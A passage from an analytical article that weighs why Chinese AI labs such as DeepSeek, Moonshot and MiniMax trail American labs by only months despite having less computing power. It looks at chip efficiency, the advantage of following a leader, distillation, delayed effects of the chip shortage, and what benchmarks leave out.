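Chinese labs may get more out of each chip. The H800 has slower links to other chips than the H100, so DeepSeek wrote software that moves data between chips while they are still calculating. It also did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which saves time and memory. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly said that American labs had not developed the same skill at cutting costs because they did not have to.

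Epoch's data provide some evidence of this. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight reasoning models within two weeks of each other, trained with almost equal compute (about 4.8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP). Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the capability index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6, but the margins of error overlap, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model.

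Efficiency is unlikely to account for the whole factor of six, because Chinese labs publish their methods. An improvement gives them an advantage only until American labs copy it, and American labs can apply it on many more chips.

Being second also saves a lot of computing power. OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its research computing on work other than final training runs, much of it to find out which ideas were worth a large run. A follower can skip many of the failures, because a rival's successful product has shown what is possible, and papers and rumours often suggest how to do it. Distillation saves more. Epoch's rough guess is that it reduces the computing power needed several-fold, which could make up much of the shortfall on its own.

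Denain and Wu looked for direct evidence that followers need fewer experiments. If they do, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Excluding its video models would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%, though that figure is probably too low. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

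The ease of following still seems the best single explanation, because it accounts for both how close Chinese labs have stayed and why they have not overtaken. A lab that saves computing power by learning from the leader's results has to wait for those results. K3 fits this pattern, since it came close to the best American models without passing them. It came out a week after SemiAnalysis had said that Chinese labs had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, took K3 as a challenge to the assumption that computing power determines capability. K3 is better evidence against the idea that Chinese labs must fall far behind than against SemiAnalysis's narrower claim.

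### Delayed effects

Another possibility is that the shortage has not yet had its full effect. DeepSeek could still buy H800s for V3, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026, and Huawei has been using up foreign parts that it cannot easily replace. American companies have been ordering more powerful chips in much larger numbers. If so, the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 benefited from hardware that will be harder to get in 2027.

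The timing is plausible, but Amodei made a version of this prediction in January 2025, and almost two years later Chinese labs are still only months behind. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in the autumn of 2026, partly because of new tests, but it has widened before and then narrowed again.

Supply could also improve. Most of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips reportedly arrived after it released V4 in April, so its next model may be the first to benefit from them. Beijing could let in the H200s in Hong Kong at any time. A forecast based on delay needs a date, and the end of 2027 would be reasonable because the rental rule should have affected at least one full generation of models by then. If Chinese labs are still about six months behind at that point, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

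### What test scores leave out

The tests may also miss part of the American advantage, since lags tend to be longer on unpublished questions. If the lag is eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, efficiency and the benefit of following other labs have to make up for a computing gap of about four times, down from nearly six.

Benchmarks also measure how well a model does a task, not how many people can use it at once. K3's scores didn't change when Moonshot stopped taking subscribers. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Huawei chips, the number reportedly allocated to DeepSeek, could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro. They estimated demand from DeepSeek's business customers and developers at 3 to 10 trillion a day. DeepSeek can probably meet this demand by sending most of the work to V4 Flash, its smaller model, but many customers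 then don't get its best one.

This kind of capacity may matter more as labs use AI in their own research. Liang reportedly told investors that the main purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help the company build the one after it faster. A lab that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can try many more ideas, but that advantage would appear in test scores only when the next models came out.
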